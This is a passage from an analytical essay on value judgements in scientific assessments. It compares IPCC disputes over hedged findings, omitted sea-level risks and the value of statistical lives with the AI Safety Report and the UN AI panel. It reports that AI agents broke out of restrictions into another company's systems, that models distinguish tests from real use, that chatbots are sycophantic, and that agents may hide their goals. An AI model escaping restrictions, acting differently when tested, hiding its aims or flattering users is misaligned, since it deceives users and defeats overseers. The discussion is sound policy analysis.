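Hedges can also help people who would rather have no finding at all. In 2021, governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on the physical science. O'Reilly describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate, and later to "dominant", which they said wasn't on the IPCC's scales. German delegates argued that statements of fact didn't need labels from those scales. The governments kept the statement about human influence, with small changes. O'Reilly thinks the Saudi delegation used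 the demand for numbers to slow the meeting and to cast doubt on whatever the authors couldn't easily quantify.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. These are the two errors in the formula, a false alarm and a missed danger. Bengio and colleagues let governments decide which error is worse.

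Scientific assessments can't supply a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe, and not only because data are scarce. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the first AI Safety Report, noted that researchers disagreed about how likely the worst scenarios were, often because they had different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks. Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to guess how governments and companies will respond, perhaps after reading the estimate. A single number would therefore include a political forecast, which is one reason to prefer findings with stated assumptions.

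Several companies faced a version of the dilemma in 2025, when they tested new models before release and, according to Bengio and colleagues, "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added extra safeguards when they released the models, without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous. This makes sense if a missed danger could kill a great many people and a false alarm mostly leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

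But a false alarm also harms people. A safeguard that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block a student or a vaccine researcher, and a well-funded laboratory can probably find other help more easily than a poor one. In this case the companies made the trade-off both for these people and for those a biological attack would harm, many of whom have never used the models.

Wording also matters when a test is inconclusive. A scientist can truthfully report that the test "did not show" that a model helps novices, or that it "could not rule out" that it does. The first version will reassure most readers and the second will worry them. A careful author could give both, though a headline writer would probably pick one. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This makes a reassuring result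 harder to trust and gives people a reason to worry more about missed dangers, whatever their values.

Some experts explicitly consider severity when judging a risk. The January 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, described three views on loss of control. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity". The last view combines an estimate of likelihood with a judgement about what deserves attention, as Rudner's argument would lead one to expect. The report's writers could describe that view without endorsing it.

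### A brief without a probability

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote about loss of control in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their restrictions and into another company's systems. The panel used the term for situations in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel pointed out that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, but made no recommendations.

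In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the brief doesn't predict severe loss of control, "nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence" that AI systems will stay controllable. This is close to what Betz recommends, because the panel states what it doesn't know and warns readers not to be reassured by it.

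Governments will still interpret the panel's statement differently. A minister who thinks that losing control of AI would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm should, by the formula, act on any probability above 0.1%. For that minister, the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't justify waiting. Another minister may want proof of danger before imposing costs on an industry, and can cite the same statement as a reason to wait. The panel has left the choice of threshold to ministers, as Jeffrey would have wanted, but it couldn't give them a probability to compare with that threshold.

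The formula is little help at this extreme, because if L is large enough, almost any catastrophe that nobody can rule out would justify a warning. If a panel issued all those warnings, people would soon stop listening, so somebody has to decide which remote possibilities are worth a government's time. Experts can narrow the choice by explaining how a disaster might happen and what evidence there is for each step. The panel tried to do this by separating what the incident showed from what might happen later.

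The press release uses stronger language than the brief, in which the panel makes no prediction. The panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, then raises a "more insidious and grave concern" that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Readers who remember these phrases will come away with a stronger sense of danger than those who remember only that the panel made no prediction.

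The UN's AI panel notes in its brief that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of their probability exists. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, call this a "presumed neutral position" and think it helps to justify concern about a scientifically contested scenario. They would rather governments relied on corporate liability, since they see a company's failure to secure its systems as reason enough to act. They also complain that the panel's language shifts blame from the companies to the models.

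They have a point about liability. A government that relies on it doesn't need to settle what chance of catastrophe is too high, and the developer bears the cost. But liability usually makes someone pay only after the harm has happened, and the panel notes that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. If those are the losses that matter most, the government still has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. On blame, the panel did write that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The press release is vaguer, and says only that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", not who overlooked them.

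### Erring on the side of least drama

Critics of the IPCC have often made the opposite complaint, that it plays down dangers it can't quantify. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out the possibility that ice would begin to flow much faster from the polar ice sheets into the sea, because it didn't think it could assess this well enough. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its report, but a planner who copied the range without the caveat wouldn't have known that the rise could exceed 59 centimetres.

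The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that leaving out the more extreme projections did policymakers a disservice. People who run coastal cities might want to know about a much larger rise in sea level even if it was unlikely. As O'Reilly notes, a levee built for the middle of the range is very different from one built for the top. In this case, the high standard of proof protected scientists from raising a false alarm but left other people with more of the risk of a missed danger.

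Keynyn Brysse and colleagues looked at a range of IPCC projections in 2013 and concluded that the organisation tends to "err on the side of least drama". They argue that this happens because IPCC authors look for consensus and want to protect their credibility, so they may leave out uncertain or controversial information even when governments would find it useful. Other critics call the IPCC alarmist, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that its assessments are balanced.

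The 2007 assessment also raised a false alarm when one chapter said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date was wrong and came from outside the peer-reviewed literature. This mistake caused a scandal, while the omission of ice flow mostly worried specialists. Authors who remember this have a personal reason to fear false alarms, because they and the IPCC will take the blame. If they miss a danger, most of the harm will fall on people living near the sea, probably years later. AI experts could have the opposite incentive, since alarm can bring attention and money to their field.

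The IPCC then changed its guidance for the next assessment, encouraging authors to report the full range of possible outcomes, including the unlikely extremes that matter for managing risk. In 2021 it said it couldn't rule out sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, a projection in which it had low confidence. A city can use that information without the IPCC telling it how high to build its levee, though a city with little money may not be able to do much.

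## Choosing which harms and which actors to assess

The adviser in the river example could consider warning the town only because somebody had decided to study the chemical's effects on people. If the council had asked just about fish, nobody would have estimated the danger to residents, and even a cautious adviser would have had no grounds for a warning.

An assessment body makes a similar choice when it decides which harms to cover. It makes this choice before weighing any evidence, so values may influence it even under the value-free ideal. The body could therefore meet that ideal in every finding and still serve some people much better than others, because it studied their problems and ignored other people's.

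No report can cover everything, so an omission doesn't prove bias, but it helps to know what was left out and why. The AI Safety Report is a good case to study because it had to make these choices twice in 13 months and made different ones the second time.

### From thirteen risks to eight

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers 13 risks from general-purpose AI, each in its own section. The 2026 edition covers eight. Both editions group their risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

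| Kind of risk | Sections in January 2025 | Sections in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

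The later edition kept all four sections on malicious use, with slightly different titles. It dropped the section on bias and five of the six on systemic risks, and added one on human autonomy, which covers how relying on AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Judging by the table of contents, the dropped sections took up about 38 of the earlier edition's 96 pages on risk.

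Most of the dropped topics concern people who may lose out when AI works as its developers intend. For example, a company can train a model on a novelist's books without paying, or build a data centre that strains a town's water supply. Almost everyone, including the companies that make the models, wants to prevent a cyberattack or a loss of control. Copyright and market concentration are more divisive, because one side often gains what another loses. However, the writers kept the labour market, which is just as divisive.

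Bengio and colleagues disclose the change in a footnote, explaining that the 2025 edition also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". They don't mention the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, which dealt most directly with who has power over AI. They may have left these out for brevity, but a reader who relied on the footnote wouldn't know that the new edition had dropped them. Vaishnaw's foreword could add to the confusion because it lists "concentration of power" among the new edition's subjects, though the edition has no section on it.

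### What survives of the dropped topics

Some of the missing material appears elsewhere in the 2026 edition, often as a possible obstacle to AI's progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computing would need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026, and a median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They use these figures to assess whether a power shortage will slow AI down, and conclude that it probably won't before 2030. Someone whose electricity bill is rising, or who lives beside a new power station, would ask instead how this demand affects them.

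The writers treat market concentration the same way. They cite an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips at any one time. They use it to help show that a chip shortage needn't stop the largest companies from training bigger models, though they could have used it as evidence of how much power one company can have.

Bias is still covered, but mainly as uneven performance. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In another, models that recommended places tended to leave out poorer areas. Bengio and colleagues call this an inequality, and their evidence is useful to readers who care about it, though it appears in a section on what AI can do. Privacy and copyright get less coverage. A table of malfunctions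 includes an AI agent that exposes a user's private image to an outside tool, and a passage on training data mentions that careful selection can reduce copyright violations.

The remaining sections still say a good deal about who is harmed. The report states that sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, overwhelmingly target women and girls. Its labour section warns that AI could move income from workers to shareholders, and cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich economies as in low-income ones. So the report kept facts about who gains and who loses after its scope was narrowed, but mostly for the harms its writers had already chosen.

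### What counts as an emerging risk

Bengio and colleagues say they now focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This sounds like a technical test that would pick out the right topics without anyone deciding whose problems matter.

A focus on risks that arise at the frontier doesn't explain the assessment's choice of topics. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't need the most advanced model, and the assessment itself notes that many of the tools are cheap or free and take no technical skill. Its section on human autonomy deals largely with ordinary chatbots and with companion apps that already have tens of millions of users. Market concentration and energy use arise at the frontier fairly literally, because developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a great deal of electricity,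 but the assessment dropped its sections on both.

The writers also want to concentrate on especially uncertain questions, where careful analysis is most valuable. This is a better reason, since far fewer people can judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus than can count who owns data centres. But the writers kept the section on harms from AI-generated media even though they describe the evidence on those harms as "robust". The UN AI Panel lists AI's effects on the environment among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody has a standard way of measuring them from mining to disposal. If uncertainty had been the only test, there would have been a stronger case for a section on the environment than for one on deepfakes.

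The writers could cite their mandate instead. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and mentioned misuse, control and cybersecurity. In the same declaration, they recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The writers were therefore allowed to narrow the report but not required to.

Wanting a more rigorous report would explain why the writers cut some risks, but not why they cut copyright rather than deepfakes. The shorter report may well be more rigorous. Its conclusion begins on page 146 instead of page 214, even though the writers added new forecasts and four scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. There were only about 30 writers, and the field changes every month, so they plausibly treated eight risks more carefully than they would have treated 13.

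The list is still defensible, because it is roughly what many people in the field mean by "safety", and a report with that word in its title has to limit its scope. But the word "emerging" makes a judgement about priorities look like a fact about technology. Brown and Havstad made a similar complaint about climate advice.

### Leaving the rest to another body

Bengio and colleagues also say that their narrower report complements broader assessments, including the UN AI Panel's. Dividing the work this way could answer most of the criticism if the panel covers what their report leaves out. When they finished reviewing evidence in December 2025, the panel had a mandate but no members. Its first report came out five months after theirs.

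The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much of what the AI Safety Report had dropped. It discusses market concentration and the divide between countries at length, and finds that current models "exclude and discriminate against many individuals, communities and cultures". On privacy, it warns about surveillance by governments and businesses, and about companion apps that collect intimate details from their users. It covers the environment in less detail, but the panel plans a separate brief on it.

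Copyright has lost the most coverage. The 2025 report had a whole section where an illustrator could read about how AI companies' use of her work might affect her, but neither of the 2026 reports has one. The United Nations panel lists legal clarity about copyrighted training data among the conditions that attract private investment in AI infrastructure, and elsewhere it asks how copyright law will adapt.

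The division of labour is also uneven. The UN AI Panel covers cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control as well as rights and inequality, so a government that reads only its report will find something on most of these subjects. It would learn much more about catastrophic risks than about who owns the technology if it read only the AI Safety Report.

It is harder to tell whether the two reports reach different audiences, because nobody seems to have studied which officials read them. The British minister for AI looked forward to showing the AI Safety Report at a summit of governments in New Delhi, while the UN panel took its findings to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the United Nations expected more than 30 of the panel's 40 members to attend. Many of the same governments take part in both processes, as do some of the same experts. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel,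 Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 AI Safety Report.

The discussion in Geneva suggests that the same harm can raise different questions in different settings. Johnson (2026) reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that legal responsibility for harm was the main focus of the second day. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN panel, told the meeting about research in 11 countries of the global South, where up to one child per classroom had reported that someone used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same kind of abuse but mostly consider technical countermeasures, such as detection tools, watermarks and filters. An official who read only that section would learn more about detecting deepfakes than about who should compensate the children depicted in them.

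The United States nominated an expert to advise on the 2025 AI Safety Report but was not listed for the 2026 one, and it opposed the UN panel. The government with the most influence over leading AI companies therefore has no formal part in the body that now does most of the work on concentration.

A specialised report isn't necessarily biased. A review of heart disease isn't unfair to cancer patients, because doctors can treat one disease without much affecting the other. The subjects are harder to separate in AI, as the case of open-weight models showed. The IPCC also divides its work, but it then publishes a synthesis of its groups' findings. The two AI bodies have no joint report in which anyone has to compare the danger of misuse with the harm of restricting access.

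### Drawing the boundary around the model

The AI Safety Report had critics even when its list of risks was longer. A week after the first edition appeared, Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report listed risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are" and didn't explain how the risks were chosen or negotiated.

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organisations acting together. On this view, nobody can call an AI model safe or unsafe without knowing where and how people will use it. Facial recognition software that rarely makes a mistake could still be dangerous, because it could be very useful to someone who wants to persecute a minority. Reliability isn't always necessary for safety either. Weather forecasts are often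 wrong, but aircraft fly safely because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Where experts draw the boundary of a system affects whose behaviour they consider changing, and so who pays for the change. Suppose an AI tool in a hospital misses a tumour. The glossary of the 2025 edition defines a "system" as AI models and other components, such as user interfaces and content filters. Under that definition, the obvious remedy is for the developer to improve the software. If the system includes the hospital, the remedy might be to hire another radiologist or to stop using the tool on certain patients. Dobbe also objects that the 2025 edition discusses "unintended" harm from the user's point of view. A patient or a busy doctor may have no way to foresee a malfunction that the developer knows about.

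"Stuck in technical terms" was a harsh verdict on a report with sections on copyright, market concentration and jobs. It better fits the final chapter, "Technical approaches to risk management". Dobbe does credit the writers with recognising the need for system safety and discussing how competition leads companies to neglect risks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues moved some way towards Dobbe's view of risk management, though they removed most of the social topics from the list of risks. They added a section on making society more resilient, and they considered what an AI system has permission to do, as well as what it can do, when discussing loss of control.

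There is also a good case for studying some dangers in the model itself. A hospital can decide how its doctors use a diagnostic tool, but nobody can decide how everyone uses a model that anyone can download, even if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Experts can test for that ability without knowing every setting in which it might matter. Whether the novice could get the materials and equipment depends on the wider system, and the writers admit that this is hard to determine.

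Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that simpler systems may be the more logical choice wherever safety is critical. An assessment body that promises not to prescribe policy couldn't adopt this advice, but it could adopt the reasoning behind it. The United Nations panel partly does so when it writes that evaluators must examine "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users".

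The complaint about how the writers chose which risks to cover has held up better. Bengio and colleagues, who list Dobbe among their informal reviewers, now give a criterion for what they include and warn that their chapter on risks isn't exhaustive. They say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but they don't say who asked for which topics to be dropped. They could publish a list of the risks they considered, with a sentence on why they kept or dropped each one. Companies and governments would probably lobby over the entries, but they can already lobby over the scope, and outsiders currently can't see the result.

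### Who is missing from the definition of AI

Authors also choose which people to mention, sometimes in a definition that few readers examine. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that official definitions of AI have gradually dropped references to the people who build it. Salvaggio's comparison of these definitions begins with the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

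| Definition | What it says about objectives | What it says about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
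| UN AI Panel, 2026 | Nothing | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system mentioned people twice, once as those who define the objectives and once, by implication, as those who design the system. The OECD removed both mentions in 2023. European lawmakers restored the word "designed" in 2024. The UN panel then left out objectives altogether and described AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act".

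Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a machine that seems to have no makers. One example is the UN panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Salvaggio says companies trained the chatbots on human feedback, which strengthened this tendency, and executives then released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. The panel's wording makes sycophancy look like a research problem, while Salvaggio's account points to people a regulator could question.

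One sensible reason for the OECD to drop "human-defined" is that modern AI systems can pick up objectives that nobody gave them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, as if it had learned a different objective from the one they had defined. If a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a company could argue that it had never defined the objective that caused the harm.

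A definition also isn't the only place to assign responsibility. European lawmakers left "human-defined" out of theirs too, yet the United Nations panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. The panel often mentions developers elsewhere in its report. It observes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Salvaggio praises one of the panel's findings, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but treats it as an exception. The charge that the responsible people are "effectively absent" from the report is too strong.

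The criticism has more force where the panel describes particular harms. The panel names the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips. But when it discusses a presidential election in which an online service reportedly showed test accounts far more content supporting one candidate than a rival, it says only that "the platform" disputed the findings. The continuing legal dispute over that election may explain the caution, but readers still don't learn whose product may have influenced the vote. As Salvaggio points out, the panel says even less about the people who label training data and moderate content, though it does include data annotation in a supply chain whose effects it wants researchers to investigate.

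Salvaggio also attributes the definition partly to Bengio's interest in catastrophic risk, which draws attention to what AI systems might do and away from their makers. Bengio's interest can't explain why the OECD removed the mention of people from its own definition in 2023, before the UN panel existed.

Salvaggio recommends the IPCC as a better model, since it has said year after year that human activity causes global warming. This is a good precedent for tracing harm to its causes, but "human activity" covers both a coal firm and a family heating its home, and doesn't identify any company or country. A claim that a particular company's training methods made its chatbot flatter people is far more specific, and the company would surely fight it.

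Where the evidence is good enough, the panel could report who trained a model, what they rewarded it for and what they knew when they released it. These are matters of fact, even if companies keep many of the details secret. Reporting them would not recommend anything, and courts and governments would still decide who was to blame. Leaving them out would be no more neutral, because a vague account benefits whoever would otherwise have to answer for the harm.

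### Weapons and the limits that governments set

Experts don't choose all the limits on what they assess. When the UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel, it restricted the panel's work to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore doesn't cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

This limit depends more on who causes a harm than on what the harm is. The panel could assess the danger if a small group used AI to design a pathogen, but not if a state's weapons programme used AI to design the same one.

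Military and civilian uses of the technology are also hard to separate. The United Nations panel describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. An army could exploit such a flaw as easily as a criminal could. The panel can explain the flaw and warn about attacks on hospitals or power grids, but its mandate doesn't allow it to assess what armed forces might do with the same ability.

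Governments had some good reasons for the exclusion. Much of the evidence about military AI is secret, so a panel that only reviews published research would have had little to review. Other UN forums deal with arms control. Military powers might also have refused to accept a panel that could examine their weapons, and a panel without them would have been less useful on other subjects. The exclusion did not win over the United States, if that was one of its aims.

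The military exclusion protects the governments that agreed to it. They commissioned a shared account of how companies, criminals and other users of AI may harm people, but exempted their own armed forces. They exempted themselves only in part, since the panel reports on state surveillance and on governments' control of the media. The panel also states the military exclusion openly, so a careful reader won't assume that weapons are safe because its reports don't cover them. It has told member states that it is ready to take on new tasks, but they would have to change its mandate before it could assess their weapons.

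## Adding up gains and losses across rich and poor

Once an assessment body has decided which harms to cover, governments will want to know how much they add up to. Suppose a flood destroys one family's $20,000 car and another family's $2,000 fishing boat. The losses total $22,000, but using that total to measure harm assumes that a dollar matters equally to both families, so the car counts for ten times as much as the boat. If the second family made its living from the boat and the first has another car, most people would say that the second family lost more.

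Adding up harms or benefits requires a rule for comparing the people affected. People hardly notice the rule when everyone has a similar income, but economists working for the IPCC ran into problems with it in 1995 because they were comparing people with very different incomes.

### The value of a statistical life

The economists were writing a chapter on the damage from climate change for the IPCC's second assessment. Some of that damage, such as lost crops, has a market price. Deaths don't, so economists often put a figure on them using the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay for a little more safety.

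*The Use of Average Damages*, a passage from the IPCC's 2001 assessment, gives an example of how to value a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, though nobody knows whose. The value of a statistical life in that community is then $1 million.

Nobody is pricing a particular person, so this is less callous than it sounds. But people with less money will pay less. If the same people earned a tenth as much, they might offer only $1 each, and the value would fall to $100,000, though they would want to live just as much.

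The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the 1995 chapter's values for a human life ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. The Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group that led the campaign against the chapter, organised a protest letter against "10:1 Life Evaluation", so accounts of the dispute give both ratios.

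### The dispute of 1995

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, complained to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In July 1995, governments met in Geneva to approve a summary of the economics report, but delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to accept it. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. The dispute wasn't simply between North and South, since the economists under attack included R. K. Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute, as the Indian magazine Down To Earth noted.

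The chapter estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause damage worth 1.5% to 2% of world output. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute pointed out that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. If governments accepted both figures, he said, the experts would in effect have told them that it was cheaper to let the planet warm.

David Pearce, the economist at University College London who led the chapter, refused to revise it and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He told Fred Pearce that a common value might be legitimate, but that the IPCC hadn't asked his team for one. He said that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for giving every life the higher value. He also denied that the chapter was an argument for inaction. In an interview with Times Higher Education,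 he said that people value risks differently, depending partly on their incomes. If everyone's life counted equally, he said, "we would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving."

David Pearce was right that no measurement could show that every life is worth $1.5 million, but the same is true of the claim that a world total should add up what people are willing to pay.

The lower value makes sense for some decisions. Suppose the transport ministry of a poor country could spend $1 million on a road barrier that would save one life. At the rich-country value of $1.5 million a life, the barrier is worth building. But if the country's people would give up only $100,000 for that much safety, they would presumably rather have the money for food or schools. They bear both the risk and the cost, so an official who used the rich-country value would be overruling them.

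Climate change is different because the people who cause most of the damage aren't the ones who suffer most of it. Asking what the victims would pay to avoid it seems to assume that they ought to pay. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued that economists should ask instead what people would accept as compensation. The two answers can differ greatly. A farmer who earns $1,000 a year can't offer more than a few hundred dollars to save her land, but she might refuse $10,000 for it. Which question to ask depends on who has a right to what, and economists can't determine that from prices.

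Meyer and Cooper made some complaints that any economist could check without holding a view on the value of life. They said that damages had been adjusted for local prices and then divided by national incomes that had not been, which would distort the comparison between regions. They also objected that the estimates left out deaths from malaria and malnutrition.

Meyer and Cooper's own estimate of losses in 2050 was 12% to 130% of world output. They valued every life at $1.5 million, but they also valued other losses at rich-country rates and allowed for more warming. Their estimate therefore doesn't show how much difference valuing lives equally would make by itself.

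### How the summary came to differ from the chapter

Under the IPCC's rules, the summary had to reflect the scientists' chapter, but governments had to approve the summary. In Geneva neither side gave way. David Pearce even suggested leaving the chapter out of the report.

The chapter had already passed scientific and government review, so the dispute moved to the summary. According to Times Higher Education, a later draft of the summary included the claim that valuing every life equally would have reversed the chapter's conclusion. Governments were more careful in the version they approved, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which stated that there was "no consensus" about how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that almost every study had given lives in developing countries a lower value.

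They then explained what other rules would do. Using a global average for every life could leave the world total unchanged, but would greatly increase the developing countries' share of it. Using the rich countries' value would raise the total "several times". The draft chapter put damages at 1.5% to 2% of world output, but the summary gives only "a few per cent". It still describes the unadjusted estimates as those "presented in this report". Readers of the summary would therefore learn that the figures depended on a disputed rule, but the figures in the chapter still followed that rule.

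Many of the delegates were certainly defending their countries' interests, but telling readers what the economists' number depended on need not be seen as political interference with science. The delegates didn't replace the number with one they liked better, and the economists could have given the same explanation more prominently themselves.

The IPCC returned to the subject in 2001, contrary to the claim in Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* that nobody dared to touch it again in an IPCC assessment. The 2001 assessment noted that many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that the whole world had to decide on, and described the use of an average, which one study put at about $1 million. The IPCC (2007) later said that the 2001 assessment had "recommended" uniform weights "in order to treat all human beings as equal". That is advice to researchers,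 so it doesn't break the promise about policy, but it is plainly a value judgement that the IPCC was willing to make in public.

### What equity weights do

Economists can also adjust for income with equity weights, which make a dollar lost by a poor person count for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. The idea is that an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have. A common version measures well-being by the logarithm of income, so losing 1% of income counts as equally bad for everyone. A $40 loss for someone earning $4,000 is then as bad as a $400 loss for someone earning $40,000, so each dollar counts ten times as much for the poorer person.

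The general formula is:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. When η is 0, every dollar counts the same, and when it is 1, the logarithmic rule applies.

Suppose 1,000 people die in a group with incomes of $40,000, and 1,000 die in a group of the same size with incomes of $4,000. The value of a statistical life is $1.5 million in the first group and $150,000 in the second.

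| Rule | Richer group | Poorer group | Total | Poorer group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $1,500 million | $150 million | $1,650 million | 9% |
| Logarithmic weights, reference income $40,000 | $1,500 million | $1,500 million | $3,000 million | 50% |
| Logarithmic weights, reference income $22,000 (the average) | $825 million | $825 million | $1,650 million | 50% |

With $40,000 as the reference income, a weight of ten removes the gap between the groups. Using the average income instead gives every life the average value of $825,000, which also removes the gap but leaves the total the same as with no weights.

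The last two rows help explain the argument in 1995. David Pearce said that averaging would change little, and his critics said that equal values would multiply the damage estimate. Both could be right, because they had different common values in mind. The total also depends on where people die. If 4,000 people died in the poorer group instead of 1,000, the unweighted total would be $2.1 billion, compared with about $4.1 billion at the average value and $7.5 billion at the higher one.

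The reference income matters less if the analyst also weights the cost of preventing the harm. Suppose preventing the 2,000 deaths in the table would cost $2 billion. Without weights, this is more than the $1.65 billion of damage, so prevention doesn't seem worthwhile. With weights, and $40,000 as the reference, the damage is $3 billion. Prevention is then worthwhile if the richer group pays. If the poorer group pays, its $2 billion counts as $20 billion, and prevention isn't worthwhile. Using the average income as the reference gives the same two answers. The unweighted sum is the same whoever pays, so it is a poor guide for governments that are arguing over who should pay.

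However, equity weights are an awkward way to express the belief that lives matter equally, since someone who believes this could just count lives. The weights produce equality here only because the values of life are proportional to income and η is 1. If η were 2, the weight would be 100, and a death in the poorer group would count ten times as much as a death in the richer one.

### Leaving the weights out

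If the logarithmic rule correctly describes how money affects well-being, adding up dollars without weights counts the well-being of someone on $4,000 one-tenth as much as that of someone on $40,000. This is true even if the analyst leaves out weights to avoid taking sides.

Some climate-economy models do this on purpose, using Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Modellers often look for the policy that maximizes the world's total well-being. If a dollar does more good in a poor country, the "best climate policy" would consist largely of enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones until incomes were equal. To prevent this, modellers multiply each region's well-being by a weight that rises with its income. The person on $40,000 gets ten times the weight of the person on $4,000, which cancels out the greater value of the poorer person's dollar. Moving money between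 them then no longer raises the total, so the existing distribution of income stays fixed.

Modellers do this because governments have never agreed to transfers on that scale, and an official who asks how fast to cut emissions doesn't want an answer that depends on ending world poverty first. But the same weights also make the damage that climate change does in poor countries count for less, and one can think that huge transfers are unrealistic without thinking that harm to people matters less because they are poor.

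Another defence is that economists can measure the gains and losses and leave it to governments to share them fairly. In the 1995 summary, governments accepted this separation for purposes of analysis, but said it was valid for policy "only if" institutions existed, or could be created, to redistribute the costs. If the people who gained from burning coal compensated the people it harmed, an unweighted total would show whether the gains were large enough to cover the losses. Without compensation, the people harmed remain worse off, and those who have died can't be compensated in any case.

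Economists are also more willing to adjust for income when they compare people living at different times. They discount future costs, counting them for less than present ones, partly because they expect future people to be richer. At a rate of 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today, and at 5% it counts as $7.60. The governments that approved the 1995 summary called the choice of rate "a question of values". An economist who discounts for this reason but leaves out equity weights treats a dollar as mattering less to richer people in the future, but not to richer people alive today.

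An assessment body can show results under more than one rule. The IPCC (2007) plotted one set of damage estimates both with and without equity weights, so readers could see what difference the weights made. In the same assessment, it also reported that estimates of the economic value of lives lost to climate change ranged from $6 billion to $88 billion. That range alone doesn't show whether researchers disagreed about how many people would die or about what their lives were worth.

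### Who gets the gains from AI
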